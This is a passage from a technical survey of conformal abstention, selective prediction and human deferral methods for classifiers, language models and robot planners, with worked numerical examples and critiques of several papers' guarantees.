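|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 53.4%, 2.3 labels | 63.0%, 2.5 labels | 75.1%, 249 labels |
| TissueMNIST | 21.2%, 2.6 labels | 36.2%, 2.8 labels | 43.8%, 4.9 labels |
| MMLU | 32.5%, 2.4 labels | 41.3%, 2.5 labels | 45.6%, 2.6 labels |

The 249 labels for ImageNet in the last column do no harm if staff ignore the list and start from scratch. If they use it as a shortlist, SOCOP is a much better compromise.

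Wang and colleagues compare the number of singletons, but a company also needs to know how often singletons are wrong. In the last column of the table, their error rate is 5% divided by the share of singletons, because the full lists always include the correct label. This gives 6.7% on ImageNet and about 11% on each of the other two tasks. For the other columns, the same division gives only an upper limit on the error rate. More singletons save staff time, but a company that wants 5% errors among its answers would still need a stricter alpha or a procedure such as InfoSP.

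### Learning when to abstain and which set to give

All of these methods add an abstention rule to a model that has already been trained. In *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees*, Feng, Sondhi and colleagues (2019) train the prediction model and the abstention rule together. For each training case, the loss depends on the prediction if the model answers and is fixed if it abstains. They add a penalty for every region of the input space where the model answers, whether or not that region contains any data.

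The best policy under these costs is to answer when

density of the data × (cost of abstaining − expected loss of the best answer) > penalty

The model abstains where the answer is uncertain, and also where it has seen few examples, even if the answer there looks easy. For classification, Feng and colleagues train the model's probabilities this way and build the prediction sets from them.

The penalty works best on inputs that look nothing like the training data. A network trained with it on the handwritten digits 0 to 8 answered for 90% of images of those digits, 16% of pictures of clothing and 1% of random noise. A network that abstained only when its probabilities were too spread out answered for 89%, 38% and 62%. On the digit 9, which neither network was trained on, the one with the penalty did slightly worse, answering for 28% of the images compared with 24%.

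The training does not guarantee any coverage. Feng and colleagues estimate coverage afterwards on held-out cases, as the share of answered cases whose set contains the true outcome, and give a confidence interval that is valid for large samples. They predicted whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using sets meant to contain the true outcome 90% of the time. The estimated coverage was 95.3% (confidence interval 94.9% to 95.7%), and coverage on separate test patients was 95.0%.

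Another test used a model trained only on patients aged 40 or under. It answered for 96.7% of new patients in that age group and 96.6% of older ones, so it abstained about equally often on both groups, although its loss was about four times as high on the older patients. It still had about half the loss of a model that abstained by a simple threshold.

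## Calibrating when a language model answers and when it abstains

A customer who asks which filter fits a kettle wants one answer. Many question-answering systems therefore return a single answer or an abstain label, never a set. A company can calibrate such a system in three steps.

1. Give every answer a confidence score. A common choice is the share of sampled answers that agree with it. Another is the average probability that the model gave to its words.
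2. Collect calibration questions, mark the model's answers as right or wrong, and choose a cut-off for the score.
3. Send a new answer to the customer if its score reaches the cut-off, and abstain otherwise.

The score need not be an accurate probability, as long as right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Depending on how the company chooses the cut-off, it can promise to limit wrong answers as a share of all questions or as a share of the questions the system answers.

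### Limiting wrong answers among all questions

Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, made the first promise. They used conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from missed labels to other kinds of loss. As *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) restates it, the loss is 1 if the system answers and is wrong, and 0 if it is right or abstains. The company takes the lowest cut-off for which

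(wrong answers given to calibration questions + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ alpha

With 99 calibration questions and alpha = 0.1, the cut-off can let through at most nine wrong answers. Suppose the model is wrong on 30 of the 99 questions, and the cut-off lets through nine of those wrong answers and 61 right ones. The system then answers 70 questions and abstains on 29.

The extra 1 stands for the new question, whose answer may be wrong. If staff had marked that answer too, they could have chosen the lowest cut-off that gives at most ten wrong answers among all 100 questions. Each of the 100 is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the system answers the new one wrongly would be at most 10%. The company doesn't know whether the new answer is wrong, so it assumes that it is and allows only nine wrong answers among the other 99. This makes its cut-off the same or higher, and a higher cut-off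 can only remove answers, so the 10% limit still holds.

In this example, 9 of the 70 answers (13%) are wrong. The first promise allows this because it only caps the error rate among answered cases at alpha divided by the answer rate.

### Limiting the error among answered questions

Much of the work from 2026 aims at the second promise. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* explains that anyone can see whether the system has answered, so it is more useful to know how often the visible answers are right.

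The argument for the first promise fails here because a higher cut-off can raise the error rate among answered cases. If the highest-scoring answer is wrong, a cut-off that only that answer passes gives an error rate of 100%. The company needs an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each cut-off and a correction for having tried many cut-offs.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, offer two bounds. The simpler one, named after Wassily Hoeffding, is

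observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2m)

where m is the number of calibration questions that the system answers at that cut-off, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. The other, the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the highest error rate at which so few wrong answers would still have a probability of at least δ. With 20 wrong answers out of 400 and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding bound is 11.1% and the Clopper-Pearson bound about 7.2%, so only the second supports a promise of 10%.

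The difference matters most for strict targets. If the model makes no mistakes on the calibration questions it answers, showing an error rate of at most 5% takes 600 answered questions with the Hoeffding bound and 59 with Clopper-Pearson. For a target of 10%, the numbers are 150 and 29.

A company that tries 100 cut-offs and keeps the best is likely to pick one that looked good by luck. To avoid this, it can fix the list of cut-offs in advance and divide δ among them. Alternatively, it can start at the strictest cut-off, test each one in turn at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. This second procedure makes a mistake only if the first cut-off whose true error rate is above alpha passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

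*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses the stopping rule and compares three bounds. The first is Hoeffding's, and the second also uses the variance of the errors, which helps when they are rare. The third treats the test as a gambler's series of bets that each answer is right, at odds that would be fair if the error rate were exactly alpha. If the true rate is alpha or higher, the gambler's wealth cannot grow on average, so it reaches ten times the starting sum with probability at most 10%. With alpha = 0.1 and the largest stake the method allows, a right answer adds 5% to the wealth and a wrong one removes 45%.

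Kotte tested these on 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with six open-weight models and targets of up to 20%. The Hoeffding bound gave a usable cut-off for 51 combinations, the variance-based bound for 72 and the betting method for 80. None of these cut-offs exceeded its target on the test data in the main run. The betting method's advantage was largest when calibration data were scarce.

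The low counts may partly reflect the stopping rule. Kotte starts from any cut-off with at least 20 answered calibration questions, but even 20 right answers out of 20 give a Hoeffding bound of 27% on the error rate. With a 10% target, the search would stop there, even if a looser cut-off with hundreds of answers would have passed.

Dong and Shinnou's theorem divides δ among cut-offs fixed in advance, but their algorithm tests every calibration score as a cut-off at the full δ and keeps the loosest one that passes, even if stricter ones failed. They call this fixed-sequence testing, but that method requires stopping at the first failure, so neither it nor the theorem justifies the algorithm. The effect is probably small, since neighbouring cut-offs accept nearly the same answers.

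### The least a system must abstain

No confidence score or bound can avoid abstention if the model is wrong too often. Let mu be the model's error rate when it answers everything. Kotte proves that any rule that keeps the error among answered cases at or below alpha must satisfy

share of abstentions ≥ (mu − alpha) ÷ (1 − alpha)

To derive this, let p be the answer rate. Wrong answers that the system gives make up at most alpha × p of all questions. Wrong answers that it withholds make up at most 1 − p, which happens if every withheld answer is wrong. So mu ≤ alpha × p + 1 − p, and rearranging gives the bound.

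At mu = 0.30 and alpha = 0.10, the model must abstain on at least 0.20 ÷ 0.90, or 22%, of questions. If it answered all of 1,000 questions, it would get 300 wrong. A perfect rule would withhold about 222 of those wrong answers and no correct ones, leaving 778 answers with 78 errors, almost exactly 10%.

The same numbers show how much harder the second promise is to keep when the score is poor:

| Confidence score | Abstentions needed to limit errors among all questions to 10% | Abstentions needed to limit errors among answered questions to 10% |
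|---|---|---|
| Ranks every right answer above every wrong one | 20% | 22% |
| Pure noise | 67% | 100% |

With a useless score, the system can still meet the first guarantee by answering a random third of the questions, which cuts wrong answers from 30% to 10% of all questions. But 30% of the answers it gives would still be wrong, so it could meet the second guarantee only by never answering.

Kotte calls the algebra elementary and credits the theory of optimal rejection to Chow and later work. The bound is mainly useful as a check before calibration. At a target of 10%, averaged over five of the models in the experiments, it requires abstention on at least 78% of questions from NQ Open, a set of factual questions, 38% from TriviaQA and 26% from a humanities exam. It requires none for extracting fields from text into a fixed format, where the error rate was only 3%. A better model directly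 lowers the minimum abstention rate. If mu falls from 0.30 to 0.15, the minimum falls from 22% to under 6%.

When answers can earn partial marks, the 1 in the denominator becomes M, the largest loss a single answer can have. If no answer could lose more than half its marks, the minimum in the example would rise from 22% to 50%, because each abstention would remove less error. This refinement made no difference in Kotte's experiments, because complete failures occurred in every task except field extraction, where the error rate was already below the target.

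### How close real systems come

Dong and Shinnou tested seven open-weight models on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They sampled ten responses per question and scored each answer by how much the responses differed in meaning. They then split the data in half 100 times, using one half for calibration and the other for testing. The table gives their results with the Clopper-Pearson bound and a 10% target, next to the minimum from Kotte's formula.

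| Model | Error without abstention | Least possible abstention | Actual abstention | Error among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 9.2% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 16.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 23.4% | 9.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 19.0% | 39.2% | 9.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 27.4% | 86.8% | 7.1% |

The first four models abstained about twice as often as a perfect rule would have. Vicuna-13B abstained more than three times as often, so its score must have separated right from wrong answers poorly. Kotte shows that when answers are graded as right or wrong, the excess comes only from imperfect ranking and the safety margin that the confidence bound adds.

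The averages in the last column are below 10%, but the guarantee applies to individual calibrations. For Qwen2.5-14B, the standard deviation across splits was 0.7 percentage points, which suggests that roughly one split in eight had a test error above 10%. Some of that spread comes from noise in the test half of each split.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds when a usable cut-off is rarely available, because every failure to find one counts as a success. At a 5% target, Vicuna-13B had no usable cut-off in 86 of the 100 splits, and the error averaged 5.5% in the other 14. Only unusually lucky calibration samples pass such a strict test.

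### Setting the answer rate first

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* reverses the procedure. The user chooses the answer rate, and the method estimates how often the answers will be right. To answer half of all questions, the company sets its cut-off at the median uncertainty score of the calibration questions. The guarantee on the answer rate follows from the usual ranking argument and doesn't require answers marked right or wrong. Choosing the answer rate suits a company with a fixed number of staff to handle the remaining questions.

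The guarantee on correctness is less solid. It comes from Bayes' rule:

share of answers that are right ≥ (share of right answers kept × share of all answers that are right) ÷ answer rate

The paper replaces the second term on the right with the share observed in the calibration set, as if that were the true probability. Suppose 600 of 999 calibration questions have right answers, and the cut-off keeps 500 answers, of which 400 are right. The formula, with its small corrections, gives 79.8%, so the "guarantee" is nearly the same as the observed accuracy of 80%. A Clopper-Pearson lower bound with 95% confidence would be about 77%. The paper reports that actual accuracy consistently exceeded the guarantee, as expected of averages over many splits, but accuracy after a single calibration could easily fall below it.

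The paper also proposes a better confidence score. The score is based on the blocks inside the network that store most of the factual knowledge. It measures how much these blocks contribute to each word, how far they turn the model's internal representation, and whether the result points in a typical direction. A separate classifier learns to combine these measurements with the word probabilities.

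Across six datasets and three small models, answers selected this way were right 75.0% of the time on average, the best result among the methods compared. The score needs a lot of labeled data, and the experiments used 80% of each dataset to build it. Giving the competing scores the same training did not generally improve them, so the extra data alone probably doesn't explain this score's lead.

### What counts as a correct answer

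All of these guarantees depend on how the answers in the calibration set were marked. Dong and Shinnou's models were wrong on 9% to 17% of TriviaQA questions. Kotte's were wrong on an average of 44% on the same dataset, although three Qwen2.5 models appear in both studies. Much of the gap probably comes from the marking, since Kotte required an exact match with the reference answer, whereas Dong and Shinnou accepted any answer whose wording was similar enough. At a 10% target, a model would have to abstain on at least 38% of questions given Kotte's average, but on at most 8% given Dong and Shinnou's error rates.

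Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, measured this effect for systems that turn questions into SQL database queries. The usual way to grade such a query is to run it on one database and compare its result with a reference query's. A wrong query can pass this test by accident. For example, if someone asks how many customers returned a kettle, a query that counts returned kettles gives the right number as long as no customer returned more than one.

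They sampled 50 queries for each of 508 questions and grouped the queries that gave the same result. The system answered with a query from the largest group and used the group's share as its confidence score. They calibrated the system for the first promise, that it would answer at most 10% of all questions wrongly, and repeated the split into calibration and test halves 200 times. They marked the same answers again with a stricter test, in which a query had to match the reference on dozens of databases. Two SQL experts also judged the answers of two of the four models, without knowing the results of either test.

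| Model | Wrong answers, one database | Wrong answers, many databases | Wrong answers, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.8% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The first two columns are averages over three runs, and the last is from a single run. Across four models and two ways of splitting the data, the stricter test raised the measured risk by 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points. The calibration had worked in every case, because the share of wrong answers was close to 10% under the grading used for calibration.

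The stricter test was not simply more accurate. The experts judged that only about 36% of the answers it rejected were wrong, as were 15% to 18% of those it accepted. Some questions were ambiguous, and Liu and colleagues estimate that about 17.5% had a faulty reference query. When the two experts agreed, each automatic test matched their judgment on only 74% to 80% of answers.

The marking also affects which confidence score looks best. In all 16 comparisons, scores based on groups of matching results looked better when the same databases were used to form the groups and mark the answers. For XiYan-32B, the stricter grouping improved ranking quality by 8.3 points under the strict marks but only 1.5 under the expert marks, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

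A company can do something similar on a small scale by having staff mark a few hundred answers by hand and compare their marks with the automatic ones. The company will then at least know whether a nominal 10% error rate is closer to 10% or to 20%.

### A learned policy with two thresholds

In *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025) add an option between answering a multiple-choice question and abstaining. Their policy gives one answer when the model is confident, gives a set of answers when it is less confident, and abstains when it is least confident. It scores each question as one minus the model's highest probability and compares the score with two thresholds, which are quantiles of the true labels' scores in the calibration set at error levels alpha and beta. Near a threshold, the policy chooses at random between the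 neighbouring actions.

Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and reward, selects alpha and beta. The reward favours accuracy, small sets, few abstentions and a mix of the three actions. Tayebati and colleagues report at least 90% coverage in every test in their main results, where each model averages 92% to 94%. They state that the conformal guarantee still holds.

The coverage guarantee doesn't hold for the policy, and the tuning is only part of the reason. The proof concerns a full prediction set built with one fixed threshold, but the policy often replaces that set with the model's top label. For example, the policy's score is calculated the same way as CP-POL's novelty score, so it can never reach the message sorter's threshold of 0.80. A policy that followed this threshold exactly would give every message a single label. If the top label were right 70% of the time,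 coverage would be 70%, not 90%.

Tuning adds two further problems. Alpha is no longer fixed at 0.1, so the theorem would not guarantee 90% coverage even for full sets. The training procedure also computes the reward on the test set, so the thresholds are tuned on the same questions used to evaluate them. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies may overfit and distort the theoretical guarantees.

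The reported figures also include credit whenever the policy avoids a wrong guess by abstaining, so they aren't ordinary coverage either. The two standard methods in the comparison never abstain, so they can't receive this credit.

The idea could still be useful. A company could tune both thresholds on one batch of questions, fix them, and test the policy on a fresh batch. If 80 of 1,000 fresh questings got a wrong answer or a set that lacked the right answer, the company could be 95% confident that the true rate was at most 9.6%. It would need to report the abstentions separately.

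### A model's own "I don't know"

The simplest system would let the model decide when to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied how models make that decision. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and it got 63.7% right. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. They told the model that some questions might have no correct option, although all did, and that it was better to be safe.

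GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. Kotte's formula implies that a perfect rule could have reached that accuracy by abstaining on about 8%. GPT-4o's word probabilities were much more informative, ranking a right answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time. A cut-off on those probabilities would probably have removed far more errors with the same number of abstentions.

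However, the model's confidence before the fifth option appeared predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty did. In another model, Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity associated with confidence. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% when they reduced confidence most to 7.0% when they boosted it most. Accuracy on answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so most of the extra answers the model withheld at low confidence would have been nearly as accurate as those it gave.

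A model's ratings of its own confidence have a similar weakness. Kumaran and colleagues found that these ratings were worse than word probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but adding them to word probabilities improved predictions of abstention in all four models analysed. In the tests of geometry-calibrated abstention, self-ratings ranked right answers above wrong ones between 40% and 70% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. Those tests used small models, and larger ones may give more accurate ratings.

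Abstention rates also depend on the model and the wording of the instructions. With the same instructions, the four models abstained on between 27% and 82% of questions, and a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, on only 4%. Newer models differ just as widely, as the test on Arctic research showed. Gemma ignored nearly all instructions to answer only above a stated confidence level until Kumaran and colleagues reworded them. GPT-4o abstained too often. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time even if the instructions set the threshold at only about 46%.

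"I don't know" is therefore a poor score for calibration, because it takes only two values and has no cut-off to adjust. The company can still treat it as a fixed rule and measure its error rate. GPT-4o answered 434 of the 1,000 questions and got 134 of those wrong, which gives a Clopper-Pearson upper bound of about 35% on the error rate among answered questions, with 95% confidence. If the company needs a bound of 10%, it can't adjust this rule to reach it.

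The instructions could provide the missing cut-offs. Kumaran and colleagues tried instructions with 11 confidence levels, from 0% to 100%, and GPT-4o's answers became more accurate as the level rose. A company could treat each version of the instructions as a separate rule, test each one on calibration questions at δ/11, and use the passing rule with the highest answer rate. It would have to repeat the calibration whenever it changed the model or the wording.

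## Passing uncertain cases to a person

How well deferral works depends on how often the system asks for help and how often the person is right. KnowNo, a planner for robots that take instructions in plain language, builds a prediction set and then asks for help unless the set contains exactly one option. D-CP, a method for classifiers, selects the cases to defer before building prediction sets for the rest.

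### How KnowNo decides to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, which is designed for ambiguous instructions. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo handles this in five steps.

1. A language model writes four different actions that the robot could take next, labelled A to D.
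2. The software adds a fifth option, "E) an option not listed here".
3. The language model answers a multiple-choice question made of the instruction and the five options. Its probabilities for the five letters serve as scores.
4. Every option whose probability reaches the conformal threshold enters the prediction set.
5. If the set is a singleton, the robot carries out that option. Otherwise, a person looks at the set and picks the right option, or stops the robot if the right option is missing.

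E is a catch-all label for actions outside the original four, so a set such as {A, E} can still be wrong.

The threshold comes from 400 calibration scenarios. Labeling them took about an hour and a half for tasks with one step and four hours for longer tasks. Because the robot keeps using the same calibration set, Ren and colleagues lower alpha until the target holds for 99% of possible calibration sets. For a target of 85%, they use an alpha of about 0.11 instead of 0.15.

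### From coverage to task success

If the set contains only the right option, the robot carries it out, and if it also contains others, the person picks the right one. The robot can therefore fail only when the set leaves out the right option, so 85% coverage gives a task success rate of at least 85%.

This argument holds only if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose that 33 of 100 tasks get singletons, 30 of which are right, and the other 67 get larger sets, 55 of which contain the right option. Coverage is 85%, and so is the success rate if the person makes no mistakes. If the person picks the right option in only 90% of the larger sets that contain it, the success rate falls to 30 + 49.5, or 79.5%.

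Some failures also do much more harm than others. In three of the 100 tasks, the robot does something wrong without asking, such as microwaving the metal bowl. In 12 others, the person notices that the right option is missing and stops the robot, which is only a nuisance. If the person could name the right action in those 12 tasks, 97 of the 100 would succeed, but KnowNo allows this only when E is in the set and is correct.

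When a task has several steps and several acceptable actions, the person must also choose the acceptable action that the model ranked highest, because the plans used for calibration follow the same rule. A person who picked a different but equally good action could lead the robot into situations that the calibration didn't cover.

Even with perfect help, the guarantee covers only the plan, not its execution. In trials with a real robot in an office kitchen, 87% of the plans were right, but only 76% of the tasks succeeded, below the target of 85%.

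### When the set contains only E

A set that contains only E is a singleton, so under KnowNo's rule the robot should carry out the option without asking. But E names no action to carry out. Ren and colleagues let the person supply the missing action when E is correct, but under that rule the robot asks the person only when the set is not a singleton.

Suppose four of the 30 correct singletons in the example are {E}. These sets count as covered, but the robot cannot complete those tasks, so the success rate is 81% instead of 85%. The proof omits this case because it assumes that a correct singleton always leads to the right action.

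Asking for help whenever the set contains E, even if it contains nothing else, restores the guarantee but adds a few more requests. E also becomes partly an abstain label, because the robot responds to it by calling a person, although E is still true or false in the calibration data.

### Plans with several steps

The steps of a longer plan are not exchangeable, because each action affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole plans. They score each calibration plan by the lowest probability the model gave to the right action at any step. A plan whose right actions had probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would score 0.3.

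The robot uses the resulting threshold at every step of a new task. A plan's lowest probability reaches the threshold exactly when all its probabilities do, so the sets contain the right action at every step in at least 1 − alpha of tasks. Alpha doesn't need to be divided among the steps. However, the hardest step of each calibration plan determines the threshold, so easy steps get larger sets than they need.

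In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences that the instructions only partly described. The target was for 75% of its plans to be right, and 76% were, compared with 41% when the robot never asked for help. The robot needed help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, so the person could rarely leave it to finish a task alone.

### How often the robot asked

In the kitchen trials, Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with an uncalibrated rule that adds options in order of probability until their total passes a chosen level. They set that level so both methods would produce the same number of correct plans in simulation. The last two rows of the table come from tests without a physical robot.

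| Language model and rule | Right plans | Average set size | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2L, KnowNo | 87% | 2.22 | 67% |
| PaLM-2L, uncalibrated sets | 87% | 2.38 | 81% |
| PaLM-2L, never asks | 62% | – | 0% |
| PaLM-2L tuned to follow instructions, KnowNo | 86% | 1.86 | 67% |
| GPT-3.5, KnowNo | 87% | 2.50 | 86% |

KnowNo asked for help less often than the uncalibrated rule, but many of its requests were still unnecessary. Asking for help in 67 of 100 trials raised the number of correct plans from 62 to 87. If the trials were comparable, the model's top option was already correct in 29 to 42 of those 67 trials.

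GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E over A and B. Calibration made up for this bias, so the plans were right as often as before, but the robot asked for help in 86% of trials. The tuned version of PaLM-2L produced much smaller sets than the original but about as many singletons, so the robot asked for help just as often. Ren and colleagues suggested maximising the number of singletons as future work. The SOCOP score later did this for classifiers.

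### What later planners changed

The catch-all option works badly when the language model seldom proposes a correct action. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, asked GPT-3.5 to propose four joint actions for a team of robots. At least one was valid at 95% of steps for one robot, 85% for two, 48% for three and 20% for ten. Raising the number of proposals to as many as ten hardly helped for three robots. The plans often ended with "other option, not listed", so a person would have had to do most of the planning for a large team.

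The S-ATLAS planner has no "none of the above" option. Each robot in turn chooses from a fixed list of 28 decisions, such as going to the fridge or picking up an apple. With GPT-3.5, the robots needed help with 4.4% of decisions at a 90% target and 8.1% at a 95% target. With the weaker Llama 2 7B, they needed help with 25% and 40%.

An uncertain robot can also ask its teammates to choose again in a different order before it calls a person. Wang and colleagues argue that this keeps the guarantee, because the order also varies in the calibration data. But if the team keeps trying orders until every set is a singleton, the order is no longer random, and some of the singletons may be confidently wrong. The main tests of success rates didn't use this step.

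A more recent planner also uses a fixed list and changes the language model itself. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small model, Gemma3-1B, to choose among six actions in a grid world, such as turning left or picking up an object. They penalized the model when the set contained the right action but the strongest wrong action also passed the threshold. They recalculated the threshold regularly as the model changed.

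At a 95% target, this reduced requests for help to 9.7% of steps, from 12.7% with ordinary training on the same tasks. The share of missions completed without help rose from 41% to 50%. Ordinary training had already made the larger difference, since the untrained model needed help at every step.

A fixed list avoids the problem of a set containing only E, but someone has to list every possible action in advance. That is easy for six movements in a grid, but a robot in a real kitchen may need an action that nobody thought of. In both planners, the person still has to pick the right action from the set or stop the robot, and the guarantee assumes that the person makes no mistakes.

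### D-CP defers first

Some cases are easier for a person than for the model, and a system can learn to identify them before it builds any prediction sets. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, train a classifier with an extra output for "defer". Training rewards this output on examples that the person labels correctly, and a larger reward makes the classifier defer more often. The classifier defers a new case if "defer" scores higher than every ordinary label.

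The company then runs the trained classifier on its calibration set, removes every case the classifier would defer, and computes the conformal threshold from the rest. When a new case arrives, the classifier either defers it to the person, who decides without a prediction set, or keeps it and builds a set with this threshold.

The deferral rule uses only the input, and the company fixes it before calibration. The rule therefore selects calibration cases and new cases in the same way, and those it keeps are still exchangeable. The usual ranking argument then gives

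probability that the set contains the true label, given that the system keeps the case ≥ 1 − alpha

The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to deferred cases, because they have no prediction set. Suppose the sets contain the true label in at least 90% of the cases the system keeps, the system defers 20% of all cases, and the person gets 70% of those right. Then either the set contains the true label or the person's answer is correct in at least 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86% of all cases. A company that advertised 90% for the whole system would be overstating what it can guarantee.

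If a system were calibrated on all cases and then deferred those with the largest sets to a person, the coverage guarantee would no longer hold for the cases it kept. Large sets rarely miss the true label, so the remaining sets would have a higher miss rate, as singletons do.

Deferring first also uses up calibration data. If the classifier defers 20% of cases, the company needs 25% more labelled examples to have the same number left for setting the threshold.

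### Smaller sets in simulation

Babbar and colleagues tested D-CP on CIFAR-100 with a simulated expert who was right 70% of the time. The table shows the results at alpha = 0.1 with the simple score, which they call LAC.

| Share deferred | Accuracy of the classifier on kept cases | Average set size on kept cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.2% | 3.26 |
| 5% | 68.4% | 2.48 |
| 10% | 69.9% | 2.13 |
| 20% | 73.0% | 2.07 |

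With adaptive prediction sets, deferring 20% of cases reduced the average set size from 4.61 labels to 2.93. Most of the reduction came from the first 10% of deferrals.

The comparison overstates how much the sets improve, because the first row averages over all photographs while the last row leaves out a fifth of them. If the sets for the deferred photographs would have averaged about eight labels, removing those photographs would lower the overall average from 3.26 to 2.07 even with the same threshold. A fairer test would compare the two methods on the same photographs.

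Combining the classifier's top labels with the expert's answers gave 72.3% accuracy at 20% deferral, up from 65.2% for the classifier alone. Babbar and colleagues report 79.0% when five simulated experts voted on the deferred cases. But at exactly 20% deferral, overall accuracy could not exceed 78.4% even if the experts were always right, so at least one of these figures must be slightly inaccurate.

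### A gap in the proof

Babbar and colleagues also present a proof that deferral leaves fewer wrong labels in the remaining sets if the classifier's average loss is lower on the kept cases, but the proof has a gap. They reason that the true label then has a higher probability on average, so the threshold, a low quantile of these probabilities, must also rise, although a low quantile can fall even when the average rises.

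Take 100 calibration cases with three possible labels, and suppose the system defers 25 cases on which the model hesitates:

| Probability of the true label | Probabilities of the wrong labels | Cases before deferral | Cases kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 and 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 32 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 and 0 | 8 | 8 |

The average probability of the true label rises from 0.71 to 0.78, and the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, falls. At alpha = 0.1, the threshold drops from 0.5, the tenth-lowest probability before deferral, to 0.1, the seventh-lowest of 75 afterwards. The lower threshold raises the average number of wrong labels per set from 0.08 to 1.09.

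The natural deferral rule in this example sends the person the cases the model is unsure about and keeps the model's confident mistakes, which then make up a larger share of the calibration set. At alpha = 0.1, the threshold rises only if the ordinary sets would have missed more than about a tenth of the deferred cases. A company can check this on labelled data before it adopts the method. The simulations suggest that deferral often reduces set sizes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

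### When a person is worth the cost

Neither method takes account of what an error costs or what the person's time is worth. A company that can estimate these should defer a case when

expected loss of acting > cost of the person's time + expected loss from the person's errors

Suppose a message sent to the wrong desk costs the company $8, reading a message costs $1 of staff time, and staff choose the wrong desk 5% of the time. Passing a message to staff then costs $1 + 0.05 × $8, or $1.40 on average. The sorter should act alone only if its expected loss is at most $1.40, which means its probability of error is at most 17.5%.

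The message about the crashing app has a probability of 0.96 for technical support, so acting on it has an expected loss of $0.32, and the sorter should answer. The message about the shoes has a probability of 0.55 for billing and an expected loss of $3.60, so it should go to staff. If staff never made mistakes, the sorter should pass on any message with an error probability above 12.5%, and the rule would be the same as Chow's.

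The person's error rate must be measured on similar cases, because messages that confuse the model may confuse people too. If staff made mistakes on 35% of messages like the one about the shoes, deferring it would cost $3.80, and the sorter should send it straight to billing. The error rate can also rise with the number of deferrals, since overloaded staff may make more mistakes.

Some errors are much worse than others, so the probability of the top label may not be enough to decide whether to refer a case. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* gives the example of a doctor examining a photograph of a patient's skin. Psoriasis may be more likely than melanoma, but missing a melanoma does far more harm. If melanoma has a probability of 4%, and the loss is 200 for missing it and 3 for a referral, treating the patient for psoriasis has an expected loss of 8. The doctor should refer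 the patient even though psoriasis has a probability of 96%, unless the specialist would also miss most melanomas.

The cost rule requires reliable probabilities for individual labels, which a prediction set does not provide. With the message sorter's threshold of 0.20, the only label in a set could have a probability of 0.96, or only 0.43 if the other three categories had 0.19 each. Under the singleton rule, the sorter would act in both cases, although the expected loss in the second is $4.56.

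### Guarding against the worst label

A decision-maker who doesn't trust the probabilities can rely on the coverage guarantee alone. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study people who want to be assured of some level of benefit with probability at least 1 − alpha. Such a person should choose the action whose worst result across the labels in the set is best. The set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − alpha, so the benefit will be at least that good with at least the same probability.

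Kiyani and colleagues prove that no other rule has a better worst case across all the data distributions that fit the coverage guarantee. The guarantee doesn't indicate which label in the set is most likely, so the true label could always be the one that does the most harm.

Suppose the company's billing and returns desks can easily pass messages to each other, but neither would notice an urgent legal notice.

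| Action | If billing is right | If returns is right | If none of these is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to billing | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Send to returns | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Ask a person | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For the set {billing, returns}, the worst results are 7 for sending the message to billing, 6 for sending it to returns and 5 for asking a person, so the company should send it to billing. Under KnowNo's rule, the company would have asked a person because the set has two labels. If the set also contains "none of these", the worst results are 0, 0 and 5, so the company should ask a person.

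Other tables with a catch-all label lead to the same choice if the safe action has an acceptable result whatever the true answer is, and if every other action could turn out worse than that for some unlisted answer. The second condition usually holds because a catch-all label stands for many possible answers, and its entry for each action has to be the worst result among them. That condition can fail if the unlisted answers are known to be harmless, for example if they are all spam.

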